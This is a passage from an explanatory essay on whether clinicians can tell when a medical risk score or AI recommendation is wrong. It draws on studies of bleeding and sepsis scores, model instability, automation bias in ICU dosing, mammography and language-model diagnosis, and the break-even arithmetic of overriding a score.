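Specificity is the share of patients without an adverse outcome whom the rule sends home. The guideline rule, "admit if the score is above 1", was more accurate than the doctors. In 1,000 such patients, it would avoid roughly 50 unnecessary admissions but send home about four more patients who had an adverse outcome than the doctors would. Someone who considers an unsafe discharge much worse than an unneeded night in hospital could still prefer the doctors. The most accurate rule in the table would send home more than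 a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome, which no emergency department would accept.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the doctors. The study leaves transfusions out of its list of adverse outcomes, even though the score is meant to predict them too, so admitting a patient only for a transfusion counts as an error.

The swaps suggest that the doctors knew something beyond the nine inputs, although a hospital looking only at accuracy might conclude that the guideline rule should decide without them. In 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 21 swaps would have raised the number of errors and two would have lowered it. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the inputs, each of those 23 swaps would have been equally likely to raise or lower the number of errors, and the chance of 21 or more raising it would have been about one in 30,000. With 1,000 identical pairs,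 the counts were 42 and two.

The other 477 of the 500 pairs contributed nothing. A pair counts only when the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and just one of the two had an adverse outcome. Otherwise, swapping the decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged. Few pairs could qualify because the doctors admitted 86% of patients. The evidence therefore comes from fewer than 5% of the pairs and concerns a narrow skill, which is choosing which of two patients to send home when the score could not distinguish them. In these pairs, the doctors nearly always chose the one who stayed well.

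A bad swap within such a pair creates one unsafe discharge and one unnecessary admission, so the result doesn't depend on how one weighs the two mistakes against each other. It also applies to every algorithm that uses the same nine inputs, however sophisticated.

A model with access to the whole record might have found the same signal in a blood test or a medication list, so this does not show that the doctors knew something no computer could. The score also sorts measurements into bands, so two men with haemoglobins of 10.1 and 11.9 can count as identical although any doctor would see the difference. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs, so the bands are less likely to explain the whole result.

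A more serious worry is that admission can affect the recorded outcome. A specialist may treat a hospital patient for bleeding that might have stopped by itself at home, and the procedure then counts as an adverse outcome that justifies the admission. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such effects. They argue that the problem is smaller because emergency doctors decided on admission and gastrointestinal specialists usually decided on treatment, and that counting readmissions also helps.

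The study tested admission decisions, and it doesn't show that these doctors would improve on the score if they saw it and chose when to override it. To do so, they would have to recognise the few patients about whom they know something important and leave the score alone for the rest. The test also doesn't identify what the doctors knew.

### What counts as bedside information

Some likely candidates for a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding are easy to name. Besides the blood thinner, ordinary practice offers several others.

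| What the clinician knows | Why the score misses it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes a blood thinner that another clinic prescribed | It is not an input, and the record may not mention it | Raises the risk of severe bleeding |
| The patient takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart | The score gives no points for a pulse under 100, whatever the reason | Makes a normal pulse less reassuring |
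| The patient has become pale and clammy in the last ten minutes | The blood results and blood pressure are from an hour ago | Raises the risk |
| The patient lives alone, far from a hospital | The score estimates the risk of an event and ignores how quickly help could arrive | Makes a bleed at home more dangerous |

The last row gives a reason to override the recommended action without disputing the estimate, and a patient's wishes can be another. Recht observes that doctors often consider benefits that an evaluation based on averages doesn't capture.

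A bedside observation can help correct a score only if the score has not already accounted for it. For example, a patient's pallor may be a sign of the low haemoglobin that already added six points to their Glasgow-Blatchford score. If so, a doctor who raises the risk estimate further because the patient looks pale is counting the same blood loss twice. The doctor can check for this overlap because the score's inputs are listed.

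What only the clinician knows also changes as software changes. Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could barely read printed characters. Language models can now process the free text of a patient's notes, so a model may be able to use a nurse's entry such as "confused since this morning". The newer Epic model already uses nursing assessments, so a nurse who is worried about a patient may have contributed to the score she is asked to judge.

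## Why is it hard to tell that one patient's score is wrong?

A doctor who knows something a score leaves out can improve on the score only if they can tell when it is wrong. They have to judge this for one patient, before the outcome is known, and often the screen shows only a number. Six obstacles make this hard, and experience removes only some of them.

### One outcome cannot refute a probability

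Even once the outcome is known, one patient provides very little evidence about whether a score is accurate. Suppose a score gives a patient a 5% risk of sepsis, but a doctor suspects that the true risk for patients with this score is 15%. If the patient develops sepsis, that outcome was three times as likely if the doctor is right as if the score is right. If the patient stays well, as most will, that outcome was only 1.12 times as likely if the score is right.

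Seeing a few more patients isn't enough to tell either. Over a year, the doctor might look after 20 people with a score of 5%. If their true risk is 15%, three of them will develop sepsis on average. But about 18% of the time the doctor will see one case or none, which is also what they would expect if the score were correct.

With thousands of patients, a hospital can measure how often an outcome occurs in the group, but not each patient's risk. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains why, using scores that estimate whether offenders will be violent again. In one hypothetical population, everybody has a 20% risk. In another, a fifth of the people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, the chances that both, one or neither will reoffend are 4%, 32% and 64%. Larger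 samples don't help, because the two populations produce the same results at any sample size. Only repeated observations of the same people could distinguish them, and a hospital can't repeatedly observe an outcome like death within 30 days in the same patient.

The exception is a faulty input, such as a mistyped haemoglobin, which a clinician can spot if the screen shows it.

### The clinician doesn't know which facts the score already includes

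In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) calls the facts behind a risk estimate its "information base". One of his examples is weather forecasters who give different chances of rain for the same day. Their forecasts can all be reasonable if they have different information. But anyone who wants to adjust a forecast for a new fact needs to know whether the forecaster already had that fact.

Suppose a patient has a sepsis score of 12%, and this score is a true probability. A nurse finds that the patient has become confused, which triples the odds of sepsis. (The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) At 12%, the odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. What the nurse should conclude depends on what is already in the score:

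| What the score already includes | Effect of the confusion on the odds | Revised odds | Revised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the confusion | Multiplies them by 3 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Low blood pressure and fast breathing, which often accompany confusion | Multiplies them by less, say 1.5 | 0.20 | 17% |
| The confusion itself | None | 0.136 | 12% |

The screen shows 12% in all three cases, but if the hospital's threshold for treatment is 20%, the patient should get antibiotics only in the first. A nurse who wrongly assumes that the score doesn't already include the finding will count it twice, and one who wrongly assumes that it does will ignore a good reason to act. A nurse who thinks the first and last cases are equally likely could average their probabilities and get about 20%, which is right on the threshold.

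The score's history can suggest whether it already accounts for a finding. If it rose from 4% to 12% just after somebody recorded the confusion, the software probably uses that entry, because tripling the odds at 4% gives roughly 12%. But staff often enter several observations together, or chart a finding an hour after noticing it, so the current score may leave out a fact that the next one will include.

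A list of inputs would help the nurse tell the first case from the last. But it wouldn't show how much of the confusion's effect the blood pressure had already captured, and in a model that combines many decision trees, that amount can differ between patients.

### Equally good models give the same patient different risks

The developers of a model choose which patients' data to use, which predictors to include and which statistical method to apply. Other reasonable choices would have produced a different model, which might have given the same patient a very different score.

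Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, studied how a model's risk estimates depend on which patients are used to build it. They used a dataset of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, and built a model that estimated the risk of death from eight predictors, including age and blood pressure. Then, using a technique called bootstrapping, they drew patients at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new sample of the original size. They built a new model from this sample by the same method and recorded its estimate for every patient. They did this 500 times, then repeated the process starting from only 500 patients, of whom 35 had died.

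| Patients used to build the model | AUC of the original model | Estimates for a patient whose original risk was 20% | Average change per patient, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | 0.80 | 15% to 25% | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.82 | About 0% to 80% | 2.3 |

The AUC did not reveal this problem. It was slightly higher for the model built on 500 patients, and it mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 across the bootstrap models. An AUC summarises the ranking of all patients, so it can remain steady while the estimates for some of them vary widely. The average change of 2.3 points also shows that most patients' estimates moved little. A doctor using such a model would get reasonable estimates for most patients and nearly arbitrary ones for a few, and could not tell which were which.

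*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose risk was estimated at 24% by a model built on data from 500 people, with a 95% uncertainty interval of about 8% to 58%. Accounting for uncertainty can change a decision even when it barely changes the estimate. In another example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over all the plausible versions of the model is 4.7%, so the recommendation changes.

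Large datasets remove most of this kind of instability, but researchers still have to choose which predictors to use. General practitioners in England use a score called QRISK2 to estimate the chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Guidelines recommend offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when that risk reaches 10%. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the score with the same predictors, using records on 3,855,660 patients in English primary care. The researchers then added, in stages, further illnesses and medicines, how often the patient had seen a doctor, the calendar year and the region. Finally, they replaced a crude method of filling in missing measurements with a better one.

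Among women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the first model, 95% had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% in the final model. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Harrell's C, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.86 for women in the first model and 0.87 in the final model. The confidence interval around the first estimate would not have shown how much a patient's risk could change between models, because on average it ran only from 9.1% to 9.9%. Such an interval reflects the limited number of patients in the data and assumes that the developers chose the right model.

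These ranges are wider than those a doctor would face on a given day. The largest single cause was a fall of about 4% a year in the rate of heart attacks and strokes, which QRISK2 did not take into account. Patients entered the study in different years from 1998 onwards, so correcting for the year raised some risks and lowered others. For patients who all visit the surgery this year, the correction would mostly lower risks, and developers can make it once for everyone. When Pate and colleagues applied the final model to patients registered in January 2016, 64% of the women and 52% of the men above the statin threshold fell below it. The model before this correction shows better how individuals differ. With the added illnesses, medicines and consultations, the women's risks already ranged from 7.7% to 16.1% and the men's from 8.3% to 13.8%. A doctor still could not have told from a score of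 9.5% which way a particular woman's risk would move.

Machine-learning models introduce more choices. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* notes that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, including the order in which the computer processes it. Clinicians rarely see any sign of this sensitivity. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found that 68 presented a simple probability, such as "risk of X = 70%", without indicating how uncertain it was.

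### Some scores echo the clinician's own suspicion

Much of a health record documents what clinicians did, often because they were worried. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates these records of clinical judgement from measurements of the patient's body. An order for an unscheduled blood test reflects a doctor's suspicion, while the result reflects the patient's condition, and the order can be the better predictor. The paper cites earlier research in which patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

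To see how far clinicians' actions alone could predict outcomes, the researchers trained neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The records contained basic facts about each patient and admission, along with the tests, drugs and procedures charged on the first day. They contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared their AUCs with published ones for models that used the full health record:

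| Outcome | Billing records only | Full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models performed almost as well as the full-record models with far less information. According to *Behind the paper*, a summary of the same study, they used an average of 120 features per patient, compared with 217,000 for the full-record models.

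This shows only that clinicians' actions would be enough for most of the full-record models' performance, not that the models rely on them. The two sets of models also covered different hospitals, and much of the billing models' accuracy came from age and other basic facts. A bill can also reveal how ill someone is, for example if it includes a ventilator. Still, a doctor whose hospital uses a score that includes test orders has reason to ask how much of the score reflects their own opinion.

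Suppose a doctor examines a patient, estimates a 20% risk of sepsis and orders a lactate test. The order alone raises the software's estimate from 5% to 20%. The doctor's estimate should stay at 20%, because the score rose only in response to their suspicion. The rise multiplied the software's odds of sepsis by 4.75, so a doctor who treated it as independent evidence would multiply their own odds by the same amount and arrive at 54%.

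The echo can also produce a score that conflicts with the doctor's judgement for no good reason. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. If the model responds mainly to the order, the score stays high. The doctor may then investigate why, which leads to more unusual orders. As this behaviour spreads, the hospital's new records become less like the model's training data.

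When a risk score depends partly on which tests doctors order, a doctor who takes over the ward at night may learn from a high score that the day team was worried. The same score is much weaker confirmation of risk for the doctor who ordered the tests, because it partly reflects that doctor's own concern.

### Feedback comes late, and treatment distorts it

People learn to correct their estimates by seeing what happens. A weather forecaster sees the outcome the next day, but a general practitioner who doubts a patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk score may retire before the ten years are up. Hospital scores cover shorter periods, but a doctor who discharges a patient may never hear that the patient died at home or was admitted elsewhere.

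Even prompt feedback is misleading when the doctor acts on the score. Suppose a score correctly gives 80 patients a 30% risk of an event without treatment, and the doctor gives all of them a treatment that halves the risk. Twelve patients (15%) have the event and 68 don't. The treatment prevented the event in 12 of those 68, and the other 56 would have stayed well anyway, but the doctor can't tell from the charts which patients are which. The predicted risk therefore seems to have been twice the true risk, and all 68 patients seem to have been treated unnecessarily.

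Pate and colleagues considered whether this effect, which they call a "prediction paradox", could explain the decline in heart attacks and strokes. If doctors prescribe statins to people with high scores, fewer of those people become ill, and the score then looks too high. But the rate was also falling by about 6% a year among people already taking statins, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' initial risk. They concluded that other factors had probably contributed.

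Treatment also affects the data a model learns from. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The low risk scores were accurate for patients who would receive that care, but a doctor who sent them home because of the scores would put them in danger. A score alone doesn't show which treatment it depends on, so a doctor may reject it as absurd when it is accurate for patients who get that treatment.

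### A missed case raises no alert

An alert prompts staff to ask whether it is right, but nothing prompts them to question the score of a patient the software misses. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alert catches 60% of them with a positive predictive value of 15%, which is similar to the newer Epic model. The alert flags 120 patients, of whom 18 develop sepsis. The other 12 cases are among the 880 patients without an alert. Staff would find one case for about every seven flagged patients they check, but would have to check about 73 patients without an alert to find each missed case.

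It is therefore reasonable to be somewhat reassured by the absence of an alert, which in this example lowers an average patient's risk from 3% to 1.4%. The danger is giving it too much weight when a patient looks ill. If a nurse would put a patient's risk at 30% from observations unrelated to the score's inputs, the absence of an alert should lower her estimate only to about 16%, which is still higher than the risk of a typical patient with an alert.

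If the screen displays nothing below the alert threshold, the nurse also cannot see how close a patient's score came to triggering an alert. With a threshold of 20, patients with scores of 19 and 1 look the same. Because the nurse has no alert to dismiss, the system does not log any disagreement for a reviewer to examine later. Riley and colleagues warn in their 2025 article that the patients a model fails to flag may be those whose risk it estimates least reliably, such as people from groups with few members in the development data.

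### What experience can change

Experience helps most with missed cases, because a good nurse can recognise a sick patient without an alert. It helps less when the clinician and the score rely on overlapping information. An experienced doctor knows that confusion often comes with low blood pressure, and will suspect that a score based on vital signs already partly reflects the confusion. But the doctor can't tell from the score alone what information the developers included. Similarly, doctors can discount a score that rose after their own orders only if somebody has told them that the score uses orders.

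A specialist can partly guard against unstable estimates by recognising unusual patients. Estimates are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, so the specialist has a reason to give these patients' scores less weight. But this doesn't tell them whether a score is too high or too low, and they can't see at the bedside what scores other models the developers might have built would have given.

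Even an experienced doctor can't disprove a probability with one patient's outcome, or see what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. A doctor with 20 years of practice has seen more outcomes than a new colleague, but nearly all of them followed treatment, and nobody tracked how they compared with the scores. Long practice under these conditions could make a doctor more confident without making their overrides more accurate. A hospital can judge the scores better by comparing them with outcomes over many patients, taking treatment into account.

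### Is proven accuracy enough?

If clinicians can rarely judge a single score, perhaps they shouldn't try. The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on accurate systems that nobody fully understands, and points out that medicine already does something similar. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because they have seen them work. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong.

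London also argues that a clinician's judgement is opaque, and that a computer model is easier to test. He would restrict each system to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, compare it with the alternatives and keep checking it. But if a system passes, he argues, more patients will die if hospitals choose a less accurate method because it is easier to understand. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, discuss the charge that this preference may be a "lethal prejudice".

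The argument is convincing for a doctor who has no information beyond the score. If a model has proved more accurate than clinicians on patients like this one, understanding its calculations gives the doctor no reason to override it. The argument also holds for a hospital that must choose between a score and unaided judgement for all its patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* applies similar reasoning to decisions about ending treatment, where greater accuracy might make up for a lack of transparency, although disputes with families often arise because the reasons were unclear.

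Validation is less helpful for the confused patient with a score of 12%. That score can match the average risk of everyone who receives it, and so pass validation, while being far too low for the confused patients among them. The 5% risk shared by the bleeding patients, some of whom took blood thinners, was a similar average. Gray and colleagues make the related point that a system's high overall accuracy may reassure people about a patient whose diagnosis remains very uncertain.

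The comparison with lithium fails at the same point. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works still knows many of the circumstances that make it risky, such as kidney disease, and can measure its level in the blood. An unexplained score comes with no comparable list of exceptions. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies to London that doctors should use such systems only for patients in dire straits, or as a kind of spellchecker whose accuracy they can confirm for themselves. But a doctor can't confirm a 12% risk by looking at the patient, the way a writer can check the spelling of a flagged word. Chan's condition would therefore rule out most unexplained risk scores for other patients, including some that predict better than doctors do on their own.

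London could answer that handling the confused patient requires more testing of the score, rather than a better understanding of how it works. If researchers found that 29% of confused patients with a score of 12% had the predicted outcome, a doctor could override the score without knowing anything about how it works. But somebody has to do this for each important bedside finding and for combinations of findings, some of which are too rare to measure this way. Until then, the score's validated accuracy justifies following it when the doctor knows nothing more about the patient, but doesn't establish how an additional finding such as confusion should change the decision.

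## Do experts notice when a system's advice is wrong?

Researchers measure how often clinicians catch a system's mistakes by planting errors or using cases that specialists have already judged. The main experiments of this kind tested recommended doses, image readings and suggested diagnoses rather than risk scores. Clinicians caught most of the dangerous doses but did much worse with some of the images.

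### The simulated intensive-care ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) set up a mock intensive-care room in London with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed the doses recommended by what the physicians believed was an AI system, and they chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

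In fact, the researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe one, for example, was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. If requests for a senior or second opinion also count as catching the error, the figure for unsafe advice rises to 92%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and counting this way assumes that the colleague would have rejected the advice. The paper's abstract reports the 92% alongside the 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations.

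Seniority made little difference to how often physicians stopped unsafe advice. The paper reports 79% for those with less than five years in intensive care and 83% for the rest, which is not a significant difference. (These two figures can't average to the overall 83%, so at least one figure must be slightly off.) The junior physicians made up for any gap by asking for help far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%.

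Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They fixated on the AI screen about 960 times on average after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 700 after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the explanations on that screen, or go back to the chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. They may not have needed to, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose of their own.

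Physicians who stopped a recommendation could still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence by dividing the change in a physician's dose by the difference between the first dose and the recommended one. A physician who started at 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and ended at 0.18 would score 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The unsafe vasopressor doses changed prescriptions more because they were much further from what physicians had planned. The average change was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute for unsafe advice and 0.01 for safe advice.

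A colleague could also talk a physician out of a correct override. Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommended dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, let the unsafe doses go ahead after first deciding to stop them.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

The physicians could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but they also stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. As with the formulas Meehl studied, the more often a system is right, the smaller the share of overrides that are justified. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so about 59% of the stops were justified. If a system instead made 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and physicians stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe advice, they would stop about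 eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of their stops would then be justified.

Stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake, because more than one dose can be safe and the patient may be no worse off with another reasonable one. Physicians in the simulation disagreed widely before they saw any advice. Among the 19 with eye-tracking data, a physician's first fluid dose differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour on average (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*).

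The loss would be greater if the system were better than its users. Developers hope these systems will improve on current care, so some of the systems' best recommendations will look odd to a competent physician. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Physicians would need to reject dangerous surprising recommendations and accept useful ones. The experiment included no useful surprising recommendations, so it can't show whether physicians would do both.

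### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Experts did much worse in an experiment with mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

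*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on brain scans. They read 20 cases both with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false. Both studies divided readers by experience, though not necessarily in the same way:

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, with a false AI finding |
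|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

When the software's suggestion was correct, the three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked their work only in those cases would not see how much experience mattered. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, so many of them may have had little confidence in their own reading.

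The mammogram readers had a suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions without any help. The aneurysm experiment makes that comparison, and its inexperienced readers were clearly misled. But each group's figures rest on only 30 readings, so the unchanged result for very experienced readers is weak evidence that wrong suggestions don't affect experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

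Software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Readers also made fewer fixations on those images and looked at them for less time. The intensive-care physicians, by contrast, had looked more at the screen after bad advice, probably because an extreme dose is surprising. A false all-clear, like a sepsis alert that never goes off, gives the clinician no similar reason to look more closely.

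### Training in AI, and advice from a language model

One possible remedy is to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

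The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice had no effect on those cases, the unadjusted difference in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

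The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the second group may have scored lower partly because it didn't get the help of sound advice, not only because the errors misled it. If physicians would have scored 73% unaided, flawed advice left them no worse off than no advice. The trial also didn't include physicians without AI training, so it can't show whether the course helped. Even after 20 hours of training, physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

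### When the algorithm is better than most of its users

Researchers choose how many errors to plant, and planted errors are often large. A working algorithm makes errors of all sizes, and its outputs aren't marked as right or wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used a real chest X-ray algorithm, which gives the probability that an image shows a particular abnormality, such as a cloudy area in the lung. Of the systems tested in the experiments described here, this algorithm is the most like a risk score, although it gives the probability that a patient has a condition now rather than the probability of developing one later.

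The radiologists gave their own probabilities under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the algorithm's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the abnormalities had no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Those who saw its output moved their probabilities closer to it, reducing the average gap by 18%, but their answers were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm didn't use, brought radiologists' answers 4% closer to the specialists' judgement. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

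On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the algorithm's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but reduced accuracy among those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence. They used the equation

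log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds),

where "strength" is the number by which the algorithm's evidence should multiply the odds. An ideal reader would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only what the algorithm adds to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the algorithm much too little weight. The version of the equation that best fitted their answers also assumed that they treated its output as independent of their own evidence, even though both came from the same X-ray.

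An invented example illustrates the two mistakes. An abnormality is present in 20% of patients, and the algorithm gives one patient a 50% chance of having it. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, so the algorithm's evidence alone multiplies the odds by 4. The radiologist's own estimate is 30%.

| What the algorithm detected | Correct final probability | Probability using the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
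| Something the radiologist had not taken into account | 63% | 40% |
| Only the shadow that the radiologist had already considered | 30% | 40% |

The radiologist ends up at 40% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. The same habit can make an expert rely too little on the algorithm in some cases and too much in others. Telling radiologists to trust the algorithm more would improve the first answer and worsen the second.

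Unlike the nurse who might count a patient's confusion twice, these radiologists knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray. The researchers had told them so and had shown them 50 examples of its output. Knowing a score's inputs may therefore not be enough to stop clinicians from counting the same evidence twice.

The weights describe the group, and individual radiologists varied. About 48% became more accurate with the algorithm's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. These results are compatible with the protective effect of experience in the mammography experiment, which measured resistance to wrong suggestions. To benefit from an algorithm, a radiologist must also accept its good advice.

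### Why a future risk may be harder to check

The results likely differ because clinicians catch errors best when they have something to compare the advice with. Any explanation is an inference across studies, though, since no experiment described here directly compared advice about doses, images and future risks.

Physicians can compare a recommended dose with a known safe range and with what they would prescribe themselves. In the simulation, physicians' first vasopressor doses typically differed from the group's average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the safe recommendations also differed from the physician's final dose by about 0.04, but the unsafe ones differed by 0.30, far outside the normal range of disagreement. Unsafe fluid doses did not stand out in this way. On average, they were slightly closer to the physicians' final choices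 than the safe ones were. Physicians probably recognised most of the unsafe advice by its vasopressor dose.

A radiologist can look at an image again, but a suggestion can affect both how carefully they look and how they interpret what they see. A risk score estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If a patient's score is 12% but should be 29%, the patient looks the same either way, and there is no safe range to show that 12% is too low. Extreme errors are easier to catch, and a doctor would probably question a 1% risk of death for a patient in severe shock. By this reasoning, clinicians would miss more of the moderate errors in risk scores than the intensive-care result suggests, but these experiments did not test that.

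The studies also differed in other ways that could explain the results. The intensive-care physicians had committed to a dose before seeing the advice, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which would have encouraged trust. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites two studies that don't fit the explanation. In one, wrong alerts increased prescribing errors, even though prescribers can look up most doses. In the other, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, although they could have read the heart tracing themselves.

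### From the experiment to the ward

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they should be in a system a hospital has chosen to use. A third of the dose recommendations, 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions and, in one group, half of the language model's recommendations were wrong. Clinicians who see an error in every third case have reason to keep checking, but they may stop if they haven't seen a serious error for months, and an hour-long experiment can't show when that happens.

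The intensive-care physicians also had no time limit, took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, and were then asked directly whether they would stop the recommendation. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at 2 a.m. has other patients waiting, and nobody asks her whether the software is wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, so the 83% may overestimate how often physicians would stop less obvious errors.

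Experiments can underestimate clinicians too. In a written case, the researchers decide which facts to include, so a doctor can't examine the patient or ask the family for more information. Even the simulation used a mannequin and allowed only one decision per case. On a real ward, a physician who gives too much vasopressor can see the blood pressure climb and reduce the dose. But a doctor who sends a patient home because of a misleadingly low score may not get that chance to correct the mistake.

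## When clinicians override a score in practice, are they right?

Records of overrides from ordinary care avoid one weakness of the experiments, because they show the errors that a score makes in actual use. Researchers check whether the original scores or the scores as changed by clinicians better match what later happened to the patients. The results conflict, partly because clinicians' tasks differed between studies.

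### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a clinician disagrees with a score about 150 patients and is right in 60% of those cases. Overriding the score every time would correct 90 decisions and introduce 60 errors, for a net gain of 30 correct decisions. In general, if a share *p* of *n* disagreements are right, overriding changes the number of correct decisions by *n*(2*p* − 1), so the break-even rate is 50%.

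This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a case of sepsis usually does more harm than treating somebody who didn't need it. Suppose a missed case is *L* times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. An upward override, which means treating a patient whose score is below the treatment threshold, gains *L* when right and loses 1 when wrong. A downward override, which means withholding treatment from a patient above the threshold, gains 1 when right and loses *L* when wrong. Upward overrides therefore break even when 1/(1 + *L*) of them are right, and downward overrides when *L*/(1 + *L*) are.

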